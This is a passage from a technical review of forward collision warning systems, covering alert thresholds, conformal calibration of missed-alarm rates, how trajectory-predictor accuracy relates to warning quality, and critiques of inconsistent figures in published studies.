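If a missed alarm is 99 times as bad as a false one, the system should warn whenever the probability of a crash is above 1 per cent. Nearly all the alerts given just above that threshold will be false, but they are still worth giving under this weighting.

The rule assumes that every alert prevents the crash. If only half of the alerts let drivers avoid it, an alert prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. The rule also treats C_false as constant, although the tenth false alarm in a week probably damages a driver's trust more than the first.

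A larger problem is that *p* has to be accurate. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.5 per cent to situations that would lead to a crash 2 per cent of the time. With the 1 per cent threshold, the system gives no warning, although the expected loss from not warning is about twice that from warning. Learned predictors may well underestimate *p* in this way, because their training data contain little hard braking. Checking the probabilities directly would take recordings of thousands of situations in which the driver did not react, and very few exist.

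Engineers can correct a network's probabilities after training. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Kılınç and colleagues cite a driving model in which this reduced the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 4.3 to 3.8 percentage points. A 3.8-point gap matters little for a forecast of 60 per cent, but it is nearly four times the 1 per cent threshold. The gap may be smaller for low probabilities, but the average doesn't show whether it is.

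### A threshold with a proven limit on missed alarms

Conformal calibration doesn't need accurate probabilities. It sets the threshold from the ranked scores of past dangerous cases, so that the rate of missed alarms has a proven upper limit. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, apply it to driver alerts in four steps:

1. Choose a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, and a limit below which a situation counts as dangerous.
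2. Collect past situations, each with the predictor's forecast and a record of what happened. Keep those in which the true score fell below the limit.
3. For each dangerous situation, calculate the score again from the forecast instead of the true paths, and rank the results.
4. In a new situation, calculate the score from the forecast. Stay silent only if it is higher than nearly all the ranked scores, and give an alert otherwise.

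With 49 past dangerous examples and a target of at most 5 per cent missed alarms, the system stays silent only if the predictor's score for a new situation exceeds its scores for at least 48 of the examples. The warning threshold is therefore the second-highest of those 49 scores.

The proof uses only the ranking of the scores, so it holds however accurate the predictor is. If the new situation is dangerous and resembles the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined ranking. The system misses the situation only if its score takes one of the top two places, which has a 2 in 50, or 4 per cent, chance of happening.

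The method needs enough dangerous examples. Luo and colleagues prove that with *T* examples and a target miss rate of ε, no rule based on the ranking can have a false-positive rate below 1 − (1 + T)ε. With 9 examples and a target of 5 per cent, this minimum is 50 per cent. The ranking has only ten places, so a system that stays silent only for the safest place misses 10 per cent of dangerous situations. To reach 5 per cent, it would have to give an alert at random in half of the situations that look safer than all nine examples, so at least half of all safe situations would trigger an alert. For a target of 5 per cent, the method becomes useful with more than 19 examples, and Luo and colleagues find that about 30 work well in practice.

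### What a worse predictor costs under this calibration

The limit on missed alarms holds for any predictor, so a worse predictor causes more false alarms rather than more missed ones. In the cut-in example, if an engineer sets each predictor's threshold so that it misses exactly 5 per cent of cut-ins, the false-positive rate is 0.9 per cent for the predictor with a spread of 0.5 metres and 36 per cent for the one with a spread of 1 metre.

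Luo and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a robot that picks up objects, not on driving data. With a target miss rate of 5 per cent, their system missed 5 per cent of failed grasps and gave false alarms in 11 per cent of successful ones. When they mixed random noise into the safety score, the miss rate stayed within its limit but the false-alarm rate rose. With a score of pure noise, the system gave false alarms in 90 to 95 per cent of successful grasps.

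This result depends on calibrating with dangerous cases. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robot failures, calibrates on successful runs instead, which limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. A worse predictor then causes more missed alarms. Safe driving is easy to record, so calibrating on it could allow a very strict limit on false alarms. To allow a false alarm in at most one of 10,000 safe situations, an engineer would need roughly 10,000 safe examples, which a test fleet could collect in days.

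False alarms also make correct alerts less effective, because they slow drivers' reactions and may lead drivers to ignore those alerts. A system that meets its 5 per cent target on paper can therefore still fail to prevent more than 5 per cent of crashes.

### The test on driving data

Luo and colleagues tested the method with the learned predictor Trajectron++ on recorded traffic from nuScenes (952 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore) and a Lyft dataset (about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds). They drew one path from each scene, because paths from the same scene resemble each other, and repeated each experiment with 100 random splits of the data. Their safety score was a distance to other road users, weighted so that those along the car's direction of travel counted as closer than those at the same distance beside it.

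Calibration used 50 to 70 dangerous examples on nuScenes and about 50 on Lyft. The average miss rate stayed within the proven limit and within 1 or 2 percentage points of the target. The false-positive rate on nuScenes was well below 1 per cent, which is good for a predictor trained on a small academic dataset.

However, the miss rate varied considerably between splits. At a target of 6 per cent on the Lyft data, its variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, although Luo and colleagues describe the variance as very low. Some of this variation must come from the small number of dangerous cases in each test set.

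The test also defined danger loosely. The calibration data came from the nuScenes validation set, which has 105 scenes. If 50 to 70 of the paths drawn from them counted as dangerous, so did about half to two thirds of ordinary city drives. The alerts therefore detected other road users coming within a set distance, which happens far more often than a crash. A real system would need a much narrower definition, and finding even 50 examples that meet it would be much harder.

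### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires exchangeable data, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. Because the threshold depends only on the dangerous examples, this assumption breaks when the kind of danger changes, but not when only its frequency does. Examples from dry city streets are of little use for setting a threshold for an icy motorway, and near-crashes staged on a test track may differ from real ones in ways nobody has noticed. The warnings may also change how people drive, a problem that Luo and colleagues leave for future work.

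The 5 per cent limit is an average over all conditions. A system that misses 1 per cent of dangerous situations in dry weather and 21 per cent in rain meets the limit if a fifth of those situations occur in rain. An engineer can calibrate separately for rain, but only with enough rainy-weather recordings of dangerous situations. Failures can also cluster, which matters little to a driver who may never face a second crash. It matters more to a manufacturer, because thousands of its cars could fail to warn their drivers on the same snowy morning.

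The limit is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 49 examples, about 29 per cent of these sets would by chance give a threshold whose long-run miss rate is above 5 per cent. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), which limits missed alarms in a fire detector, describes a stricter alternative by Tong and colleagues that keeps the miss rate below the target with high probability. With 59 dangerous examples, an engineer can have 95 per cent confidence in a 5 per cent limit by setting the threshold at the highest of the examples' scores, although such a cautious threshold causes more false alarms. Luo and colleagues' formula implies that the same confidence would take about 600 examples.

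Luo and colleagues also used the datasets' labelled positions of other road users, so their test did not include vehicles that a car's sensors would have missed. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a conformal guarantee for an object detector accounts for undetected objects only if the method calibrates the detector's confidence threshold or enlarges the detected boxes until they cover the missed objects. Enlarging boxes fails when the detector finds nothing in the image.

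The guarantee also doesn't cover lead time, so an alert half a second before impact counts as a success. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) add a required lead time to the calibration. They simulated an aircraft manoeuvre until the sideways acceleration exceeded a safety limit, then used the data from 0.25 seconds earlier as the dangerous example. With 50 unsafe runs for calibration, the share of unsafe test runs without an alert by that moment stayed below the target. A score based on the predicted acceleration also gave fewer false alarms than one based on the current acceleration.

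A collision warning could use the same method with examples taken 2.5 seconds before impact. At that point, dangerous situations look more like safe ones, so the longer lead time would again cause more false alarms.

A car also checks for danger many times during an approach. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the limit on missed alarms for a single moment also holds for a whole run, because a run with no alerts has none at its final moment, where the limit already applies. But repeated checks give a safe run more chances to trigger a false alarm, and the proof doesn't limit how often that happens.

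Other recent driving research uses conformal methods for different purposes. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) applies one to choosing an automated car's own path. Hu and colleagues use one to put calibrated intervals around the paths in their collision warning system, whose alert threshold adapts to recent risk. Neither study tests whether drivers would benefit from a conformal alert threshold.

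### Consecutive detections, staged alerts and driver-specific tuning

Requiring several forecasts in a row to predict danger filters out brief errors but also causes missed alarms. If each forecast detects a real danger 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, five forecasts in a row will all detect it only 59 per cent of the time. The engineer then has to lower the threshold for each forecast, which brings back some of the false alarms.

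However, the delay makes a false overlap in each forecast more likely, because the system must predict further ahead. If the wait takes 0.4 seconds, a system that needs two seconds of lead time must start from a forecast 2.4 seconds ahead. With the spread assumed at the start of this section, the chance of a false overlap in each forecast then rises from 1 in 60 to 1 in 26.

*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) shows a fair way to compare such rules. The study tested alerts that required one threshold crossing against alerts that required two in a row. It set each rule's threshold to detect the same share of icing events before comparing false alarms and lead times. Without that adjustment, a stricter rule would appear to reduce false alarms even if it only detected fewer events.

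Staged alerts allow more false alarms at an early stage but make them less intrusive. In Jones and Hansman's simulator experiment, 24 students each faced eight hazards. A discreet visual alert appeared at a TTC of 5.4 seconds, and a more conspicuous one with sound followed at 2.4 seconds. In one version, the early alert was a frame around the hazard. The table shows how often drivers let the TTC fall below 2.4 seconds.

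| Warning | Hazards that reached the late threshold | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 48 | 2 |
| Late alert only | 23 of 48 | 3 |
| Early alert, fixed icon | 20 of 48 | 2 |
| Early alert, frame around the hazard | 12 of 48 | 1 |

The early alert made little difference unless it showed drivers where to look. Too few collisions occurred to distinguish the systems. In a training drive, before drivers knew that the car had a warning system, all three collisions with the main hazard involved drivers who received early alerts. Only 16 drivers received early alerts in that drive, but the result suggests that an unfamiliar early alert can confuse people.

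Each driver received only two planned false alarms, both from the early stage, so the experiment hardly tested the main drawback of early warnings, which is more false alarms. With the assumed spread of forecast errors, a forecast 5.4 seconds ahead would falsely predict an overlap with more than one in five cars in the next lane.

Unlike adjusting a common threshold, tuning the threshold to each driver adds information about the driver. In the 2014 simulation by Rakhshan and colleagues, this roughly halved the share of false alerts without raising the miss rate. Each driver's threshold was their average reaction time plus 0.47 seconds. A common threshold has to suit the drivers who react most slowly, so drivers with fast reactions receive most of its false alarms.

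Setting the threshold from a driver's own reaction times requires data on that driver and risks late warnings. Rakhshan and colleagues estimate that five observed reactions in a given type of situation are enough for a very good estimate of a driver's reaction times, and 50 for a nearly perfect one. They assume that those times vary with a standard deviation of only 0.2 seconds. If a driver who averages 1.1 seconds is looking at a phone and takes 2 seconds, a warning timed for the average comes too late in a situation where the driver especially needs it.

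### How to report the trade

A single accuracy score doesn't show how many false alarms come with earlier warnings. It is more useful to fix the number of false alarms per hour and report the share of events caught with a stated lead time. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results this way for cars with driving assistance that steers or controls speed. The predicted events are drivers switching the assistance on or taking back control, not crashes, so the reporting format is more relevant to collision warnings than the numbers are.

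The benchmark uses 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people. For each model, Wang and colleagues adjust the threshold until it produces a set number of false alarms per hour on the test drives. The table gives the best model for each task at one false alarm per hour.

| Event | Caught | At least 1 s early | At least 2 s early | At least 3 s early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver switches assistance on | 7.3% | 6.9% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
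| Driver takes over, with pedal and steering inputs visible to the model | 28.1% | 27.7% | 24.0% | 12.4% |
| Driver takes over, predicted before any such input | 2.2% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0% |

Fewer than half of the takeovers caught in the middle row were caught with three seconds' notice. The bottom row shows that most of the model's performance came from detecting an action the driver had already begun. Raising the false-alarm budget from half a false alarm an hour to two increased the share of takeovers caught in the middle row only slightly, from 26.7 to 29.5 per cent.

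Results in other units are hard to compare with these. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* reports that alarms set for a 2 per cent false-alarm rate detected 33.1 per cent of takeovers, and detected 19.8 per cent at least one second early. The 2 per cent is a share of selected time windows, not an hourly rate.

Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, measure how well a dashcam system recognises an accident 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds ahead, and count only settings with a false-positive rate of at most 10 per cent. They consider more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable, but their cap seems far too loose to prevent this. Their safe examples are clips half a second long. A minute contains 120 such clips, so a 10 per cent rate would flag 12 of them, although neighbouring clips would often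 belong to the same alarm.

Zhao and colleagues measure lead time more carefully than earlier studies, which counted it from the first alarm in an accident video, even if that alarm came before any sign of the accident. This sometimes produced average lead times of more than 3 seconds. Zhao and colleagues count only alarms after the first visible sign, which appeared 1.66 to 1.86 seconds before the accident on average in their two datasets. They also give missed accidents a lead time of zero, so a system can't improve its average by detecting only the easy cases.

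A collision warning would need a much stricter limit on false alarms than the one in *BATON*. For someone who drives an hour a day, the industry guideline of less than one nuisance alert a week works out to less than about 0.14 alerts an hour. Wang and colleagues' takeover results come from 16 hours of test driving, and that limit would allow only two false alarms in that time. At that limit, estimating the false-alarm rate from 30 false alarms would take about 210 hours of test driving, more than the 205 hours in their whole dataset.

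## Whether a better predictor gives a better warning

The argument for using a learned predictor in a collision warning system is that its lower displacement error on recorded traffic should also hold in the seconds before a crash. More accurate paths should improve the threat estimate, which should let the system detect more dangers, or detect them sooner, with the same number of false alarms. The earlier hard-braking example supports this in theory, since an exact forecast gave 0.7 seconds more warning than constant velocity, but the experimental support is weaker.

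### Benchmark accuracy in difficult traffic

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained three neural predictors, each in a full-sized and a smaller version. They ran all six in 50 simulated scenes built from real driving logs. The scenes included merges and crossings where two road users would arrive at almost the same time.

On recordings like those used in training, the networks' minADE over six seconds ranged from 0.50 to 1.20 metres. In the simulated scenes it ranged from 0.87 to 1.18 metres. The order of the networks stayed almost the same, and all six still had much lower error than the constant-velocity prediction, at 2.93 metres. Networks with lower benchmark error therefore also tended to predict better in difficult traffic, but the gap between the best and worst networks shrank by more than half.

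Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested eight predictors, from constant velocity to large neural networks, in a simulated automated car and scored the car's safety, speed and smoothness. The driving score had no significant correlation with a predictor's average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data, but it correlated strongly with the ADE measured during the simulated drives.

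Tran and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to a "dynamics gap". An automated car acts on its forecasts and other drivers respond, which creates traffic situations that the recordings don't contain. With FCW, the driver behaves much as drivers in the recordings did until the alert sounds, so recorded data should be a better guide for FCW than for automated driving.

Computing time also affected the results. With one of the two planners (the software that chooses the car's speed), constant velocity gave the best driving when the simulation ran in real time, because it took only a millisecond to compute. Constant acceleration was best when the simulation ran 10 or 30 times slower, and no neural network was best at any simulation speed.

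### Accurate paths and good decisions

Bouzidi and colleagues also included an "oracle", which replays the true future paths of the other road users and so has no prediction error. They combined each predictor with two planners, one that plans for only the most probable path of each road user and one that plans for several.

| Predictor | Benchmark minADE | Collisions, one-path planner | Collisions, several-path planner |
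|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR, smaller version | 0.64 m | 16% | 2% |
| Simple equations of motion | 2.2–3.9 m | 18% | 4% |

Even with perfect forecasts, the one-path planner collided in 6 of the 50 scenes. Changing the planner removed five of those collisions, more than any change of predictor did with either planner. The differences between predictors are too small to rank them, because a single collision changes the collision rate by 2 percentage points. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car, which may have caused some of the collisions.

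Accuracy still had some value in the overall driving scores, which also count progress and comfort. With the several-path planner, every neural network scored higher than the simple equations, but the smaller MTR beat the more accurate Wayformer. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the one-path planner does worse when forecasts jump from one moment to the next, but Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such jumps and driving performance. The jumps could matter more for a warning, because an alert can't be taken back, while a planner can correct its course a moment later.

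Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, point out that forecasts with equal scores can lead to very different decisions. They propose scores that give more weight to errors that would change the car's plan. For an FCW system, such a score would give a great deal of weight to errors in predicting the car ahead and little to errors in predicting a car two lanes away. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) also criticizes standard scores for treating harmful and harmless errors alike.

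Scores closer to the driving task seem to predict driving performance better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight automated driving systems. A combined score for safety, progress and comfort on recorded data had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving performance in simulation, although the correlation for the collision part of that score was only 0.45. Earlier work found no reliable correlation for ADE or FDE.

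A better motion model may also add little in plain rear-end conflicts. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* compared several TTC formulas in 30 simulated truck crashes. At 1.38 seconds before impact, the formulas with richer motion models cut the error by about 20 per cent for sideswipes but made no difference for rear-end crashes. Most alerts must sound earlier than that, and the choice of model can make more difference when the prediction covers a longer time.

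### The same predictor with different warning rules

Jami and colleagues changed the warning rule but kept the same predictor, a constant-acceleration model. They simulated 150 cars on a crowded two-kilometre loop for 90 minutes, with 3 per cent of drivers distracted. The cars shared their positions by radio. Drivers who received an alert braked as hard as they could after 1.3 seconds.

There were 42 crashes on average without warnings and 19 with CAMP's inverse-TTC model. With an algorithm developed for NHTSA, there were 11 at the early setting, 14 at the intermediate setting and 19 at the late setting. The early setting and the CAMP model used the same predictor and gave nearly the same number of alerts, 2,361 and 2,268. Jami and colleagues counted about 27 per cent of the alerts as useful in both cases, but there were eight fewer crashes with the early setting.

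That difference could be partly chance, since crash counts this small vary a lot between runs. The count of useful alerts is also doubtful, because it is meant to cover alerts that turned a crash into a near-crash, but the early setting has 646 of them and only 42 crashes happened without warnings. Both rules gave about ten alerts per hour of driving, far more than a real driver would accept.

### A complete warning system with a learned predictor

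In November 2025, Hu and colleagues published a system that covers every step from vehicle tracks to alert. Its network applies spatial attention across vehicles less than 30 metres apart, then temporal attention across their recent motion. For each vehicle, it predicts 12 future positions and an interval around each. After conformal calibration, the intervals contained the true position 91.3 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent.

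The software then adds up three kinds of risk:

R = w₁ R_pred + w₂ R_kin + w₃ R_geo

R_pred = (1 / d_min) × e^(−TTC/τ) × (1 + σ)

R_kin = v_rel / v_safe + γ a_rel / a_max

R_geo = 1 + β |κ| v_ego

The first term uses the forecast, through the smallest predicted distance (d_min), the predicted time to collision (TTC) and the uncertainty of the prediction (σ). The second uses the current relative speed and acceleration, divided by reference values. The third increases with the ego vehicle's speed and the curvature of the road (κ). Hu and colleagues set γ to 1 and β to 0.5, but don't give the weights w, the time constant τ or the reference values, so readers can't tell how much of the risk score depends on the forecast.

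Suppose the gap is 28 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, so impact is 2.8 seconds away. Over a horizon of 1.2 seconds, the smallest predicted distance is 16 metres. An error of 1.5 metres at the end of the forecast, which is typical for this network, changes 1/d_min by about a tenth. Forecast error does not change the contribution of the present relative speed to the score.

The alert sounds when R exceeds a threshold that adapts to recent driving:

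threshold = μ + λ s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the last 50 risk values, including the current one. At ten values a second, this window covers 5 seconds. The best λ was 2.2.

Hu and colleagues compared the system with five others, two of which combine a TTC rule with a published neural predictor, either HiVT or Trajectron++. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, recall is the share of dangerous cases that trigger an alert, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

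| System | F1 | False-positive rate | Mean lead time | Missed, as reported | Missed, from recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.912 | 8.2% | 2.8 s | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| HiVT with TTC | 0.845 | 12.4% | 2.5 s | 9.5% | 17.6% |
| Learned risk classifier | 0.834 | 13.8% | 2.2 s | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| Trajectron++ with TTC | 0.823 | 14.5% | 2.3 s | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| Predictive control | 0.812 | 15.6% | 2.4 s | 10.8% | 20.6% |
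| Enhanced TTC rule | 0.768 | 18.7% | 2.1 s | 13.4% | 25.4% |

The full system differs from the enhanced TTC rule in its predictor, its risk formula and its threshold, so its lead over that rule can't be credited to the predictor. Comparing HiVT with Trajectron++ is fairer because both feed a TTC rule. HiVT had the smaller final error, about 1.7 metres against 1.89, and its warnings were better on every measure in the table. This is the best evidence in the study that a better predictor gives a better warning.

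### What happened when parts were removed

Hu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of their own system one at a time.

| Change | ADE | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM in place of the recurrent layer | 0.71 m | 0.918 |
| None (full system) | 0.73 m | 0.912 |
| No collision penalty in training | 0.75 m | 0.903 |
| Simpler graph layer | 0.79 m | 0.895 |
| Single attention head | 0.81 m | 0.912 |
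| No spatial attention | 0.92 m | 0.912 |
| No temporal attention | 0.98 m | 0.912 |
| No adaptive threshold module | 0.73 m | 0.834 |
| Fixed threshold | 0.73 m | 0.768 |

Removing spatial attention raised the ADE by 26 per cent but left F1 unchanged at 0.912. Using a fixed threshold lowered F1 to 0.768 without changing the ADE. Taken at face value, these results mean that the quality of the warning depends on the threshold and hardly at all on the predictor.

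But in the first four rows, F1 falls steadily as the ADE rises. If a rise of 0.06 metres lowers F1 by 0.017, a rise of 0.25 metres should lower it too. Three different networks are also unlikely to produce the same F1 to three decimal places when their forecasts enter the risk score. The simplest explanation is that Hu and colleagues measured only the ADE for those three versions and carried over the F1 of the full system. In that case, only the rows where F1 changes show how prediction error affects it, and they support the argument for better prediction.

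The two lowest scores are also odd. The 0.768 for a fixed threshold equals the F1 of the enhanced TTC rule, and the 0.834 without the adaptive module equals that of the learned risk classifier. Both matches could be coincidences.

### Figures that do not fit together

A recall of 0.896 means that the system missed 10.4 per cent of dangerous cases, not the reported 6.8 per cent. The same error appears throughout the table, and the rival systems' reported miss rates are only slightly more than half of what their recall implies.

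A system's precision, recall and false-positive rate together also determine what share of the test cases was dangerous. This share should be the same for all systems tested on the same cases, but it is 54 per cent for the system by Hu and colleagues and 49 to 50 per cent for the five rivals. If half the cases were dangerous, the new system's precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of 7.0 per cent instead of 8.2.

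About half of the cases were dangerous, which inflates the precision of all six systems. If one situation in 10,000 were dangerous, only about one alert in 900 would be correct at the same detection rates.

Hu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which cases to label dangerous. The datasets they name are recordings of ordinary traffic, with few if any crashes, so the labels probably came from a formula. If that formula resembled their own risk score, the test would favour their system. The lead time must also depend on an estimated moment of impact.

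The stated horizon is doubtful too. According to the paper, a constant-velocity forecast on NGSIM was wrong by 5.83 metres after 1.2 seconds. A vehicle would have to brake or accelerate at 8.1 metres per second squared to get that far from its predicted position. That is as hard as an emergency stop, and the average car in rush-hour traffic doesn't brake or accelerate that hard. Bouzidi and colleagues measured a constant-velocity error of 7.85 metres on urban data, but that was after six seconds.

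A mistake about the time step could explain this. The network uses 8 past positions and predicts 12, the usual numbers in pedestrian prediction, where the steps are 0.4 seconds apart. If the steps were also 0.4 seconds here, the horizon would be 4.8 seconds, and 5.83 metres would be close to the 6.25 metres that Ning and colleagues found for constant velocity at 5 seconds. A 4.8-second horizon would also explain the lead time of 2.8 seconds, which is longer than a 1.2-second forecast. But this is a guess, and the paper repeatedly gives the horizon as 1.2 seconds.

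### Which rising risks trigger the adaptive threshold

The formula for the adaptive threshold is fully specified, so it can be tested without data. Suppose the risk has risen in a straight line for the last 50 values, by one unit each time. The latest value is 24.5 units above the mean of the window, and the standard deviation is 14.6 units. That puts the latest value 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, but an alert requires 2.2. A steeper line increases the distance from the mean and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so no straight-line rise that fills the window triggers an alert, however steep.

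The table gives the result for other shapes, with ten risk values a second and no noise.

| Risk over time | Alert |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump to a new level | For the first 0.8 s |
| Straight rise after a flat period | For the first 2.5 s |
| Straight rise for the past 5 s or more | None |
| Growth that doubles at least every 1.9 s | For as long as the growth lasts |
| High and constant | None |

The rule therefore detects changes in risk rather than its level. When a lead vehicle brakes suddenly, the relative acceleration jumps and the alert sounds immediately. This is consistent with the system's F1 being highest, at 0.95, in sudden-braking scenes. A driver who has been tailgating for ten seconds gets no alert, because the high risk has become the baseline.

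When a car steadily approaches a slower one on a straight road, the relative speed is constant, so only the forecast term changes, growing as the predicted distance shrinks. Without the exponential factor, which would make the alert even earlier, the risk crosses the threshold at a TTC of 5.1 seconds at any closing speed, because the closing speed cancels out. The adaptive threshold therefore acts as a fixed, very early TTC threshold in this situation. For the two cars closing at 10 metres per second, the alert comes at a gap of 51 metres, before NHTSA's "too early" limit of about 45 metres. For two cars closing at 1 metre per second in a queue, it comes at 5 metres.

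Noise can also cause false alarms. If the risk is constant apart from random prediction errors that follow a bell curve, about 1.2 per cent of the values exceed the threshold. That would be seven a minute if the errors were independent, and fewer in practice. Halving the prediction error halves the standard deviation and lowers the threshold in proportion, so just as many values exceed it. A more accurate predictor would therefore not reduce these false alarms under this rule. The published rule has no minimum risk below which no alert sounds, and a practical version would need one.

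Hu and colleagues varied λ between 1.5 and 3.0 for different driving modes. At 1.5, every linear rise in risk that fills the window triggers an alert, even if the risk starts out negligible and rises only slightly.

### Warnings without predicted paths

If displacement error is a poor guide to warning quality, an engineer could skip trajectory prediction and train a network to recognise danger directly, as in BADAS, Nexar's dashcam model. A general-purpose video network called V-JEPA2 processes 16 frames at a time, and a small network converts its output into the probability that the ego vehicle will be in a collision.

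Goldshmidt and colleagues trained an open version on 1,500 public videos and a commercial version on 40,000 private ones, half of them collisions or near-collisions and half normal driving. Counting near-collisions as dangerous gave them many more examples than crashes alone. They also found that in three older datasets of accident videos, the car with the camera was not involved in 40 to 92 per cent of the accidents. A model trained on such videos learns to warn about crashes that don't involve its own car.

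They compared BADAS with two older accident-prediction networks and an open-source FCW program, which detects objects and lanes in the video and alerts when an object is too close. The main test used 672 videos with a collision or near-collision and 672 without. AUC is the chance that a random dangerous video gets a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| System | AUC | Mean time from alert to accident |
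|---|---|---|
| Older networks | 0.48 and 0.54 | 9.1 s and 9.8 s |
| Open-source FCW | 0.64 | 8.7 s |
| BADAS, open version | 0.88 | 4.9 s |
| BADAS, commercial version | 0.91 | 3.9 s |

These differences are large, but the test videos came from the same company as BADAS's training videos, and all the authors work there. On DoTA, an outside dataset with 327 usable collisions, the commercial version's AUC was 0.72 and the open-source program's was 0.69. The paper describes the open-source program as a baseline for deployed camera systems, but the program has no radar and seems to use only a distance threshold, so a production car would probably do better.

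Ten people trained in defensive driving marked when they would have acted in 726 collisions, and the median was 1.7 seconds before impact. BADAS alerted an average of 3.9 seconds before impact, which could mean that it recognises danger earlier than people do, or that some alerts were false alarms that happened to precede a crash. Goldshmidt and colleagues expect such early predictions to appear as false alerts on the road.

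Another of their experiments shows the familiar trade-off between warning time and false alarms. Training the model to recognise danger up to 2 seconds before a collision, instead of 1 second, raised the mean warning time from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds and recall from 90 to 96 per cent, but precision fell from 79 to 74 per cent. If half of the videos were safe, as in the main test, the share of safe videos with an alert rose from 24 to 34 per cent.

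BADAS shows that a system can produce a useful danger score without predicting explicit paths. But its results don't show that predicting paths is a disadvantage, because none of the systems it was compared with combined a modern trajectory predictor with a sensible warning rule or had 20,000 collisions and near-collisions to train on.

### Combining a rule with a learned correction

A network can also adjust a physical rule instead of replacing it. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, describe a score called FutureRisk that starts from a simple formula for the time a driver needs:

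required time = reaction time + closing speed / available braking + a margin for uncertainty

A network adjusts the required time to the situation, but only between half and twice its typical value. A second output estimates when a collision or a hard evasive manoeuvre will occur. The risk is high if either is likely to happen within the required time. A learned correction, also limited in size, then refines the result.

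On 1,656 test scenes from the accident dataset DeepAccident, FutureRisk separated collisions from other scenes with an AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.685 for the best TTC rule. A purely learned score, trained on ordinary driving and applied without retraining, had an AUC of 0.567, which suggests that the physical formula helps when the test data differ from the training data.

Another TTC measure in the same comparison used the true future paths, so its prediction error was zero. Even so, its AUC was 0.646, lower than the 0.685 for a TTC that simply assumed each vehicle would hold its present speed and rate of turn. Luo, Jiang and colleagues explain that the measure checks for overlap frame by frame and can miss brief contacts.

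FutureRisk can't issue warnings in its present form, because it takes the recorded future as input and scores a drive after it ends. Luo, Jiang and colleagues leave a live version to future work.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

None of these studies changes only the predictor in a warning system and then measures the warnings. An experiment that did so would test every predictor on the same tracks, with realistic sensor noise, and use the same threat measure. It would also assume in every test that the driver of the ego vehicle does not react.

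Predictors should be compared at the same false-alarm rate, not the same threshold. Kılınç and colleagues did this for lane changes by setting the threshold so that 5 per cent of the cars that stayed in their lane caused a false alarm, then measuring how early the method detected real lane changes. They recorded both when the score first crossed the threshold and when it began to stay above it, which separates a chance early crossing from a stable warning.

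*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares monitors that watch the plans of automated cars, holding the number of false alarms per minute of driving fixed. It counts a run of consecutive alarms as one event. At one false alarm every two minutes, the best monitor caught between 34 and 54 per cent of the collision episodes, depending on the driving system. At one every 30 seconds, it caught 71 to 84 per cent.

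The labels would have to come from real crashes and near-crashes, or from a simulation in which the driver does nothing, not from a risk formula that resembles one of the systems being compared. The test would compare the share of dangerous events that each system catches at least 2.5 seconds before impact.

Comparing two predictors takes a manageable number of events. Suppose both run on the same dangerous events, one warns in time in 80 per cent of them and the other in 85 per cent, and they disagree on one event in ten. About 310 dangerous events would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Nexar's public test set alone has 672, but it contains video rather than the tracks that a trajectory predictor needs.

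The comparison should include constant-velocity and constant-acceleration predictors, a small and a large neural network, and an oracle that knows the true paths of the other vehicles. The difference between the constant-acceleration and oracle results would show how much any better predictor could gain under the same warning rule. If the oracle gave timely warnings for only a few more events, improving the threshold, the sensors or the alert itself would help more than a more accurate network.

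## Reliability in dense highway and urban traffic

A warning system that works well behind a single car on a motorway may sound far too often on a street full of parked cars and turning vehicles. In this section, reliability means the number of false or missed alarms per mile or hour in a stated kind of traffic. Hu and colleagues' F1 of 0.95 for sudden braking comes from selected scenes, so it does not measure reliability in this sense.

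Whether false alarms are counted per mile or per hour matters in dense traffic. One false alarm every 20 miles means one every 20 minutes at 60 mph, but one every two hours in a jam moving at 10 mph.

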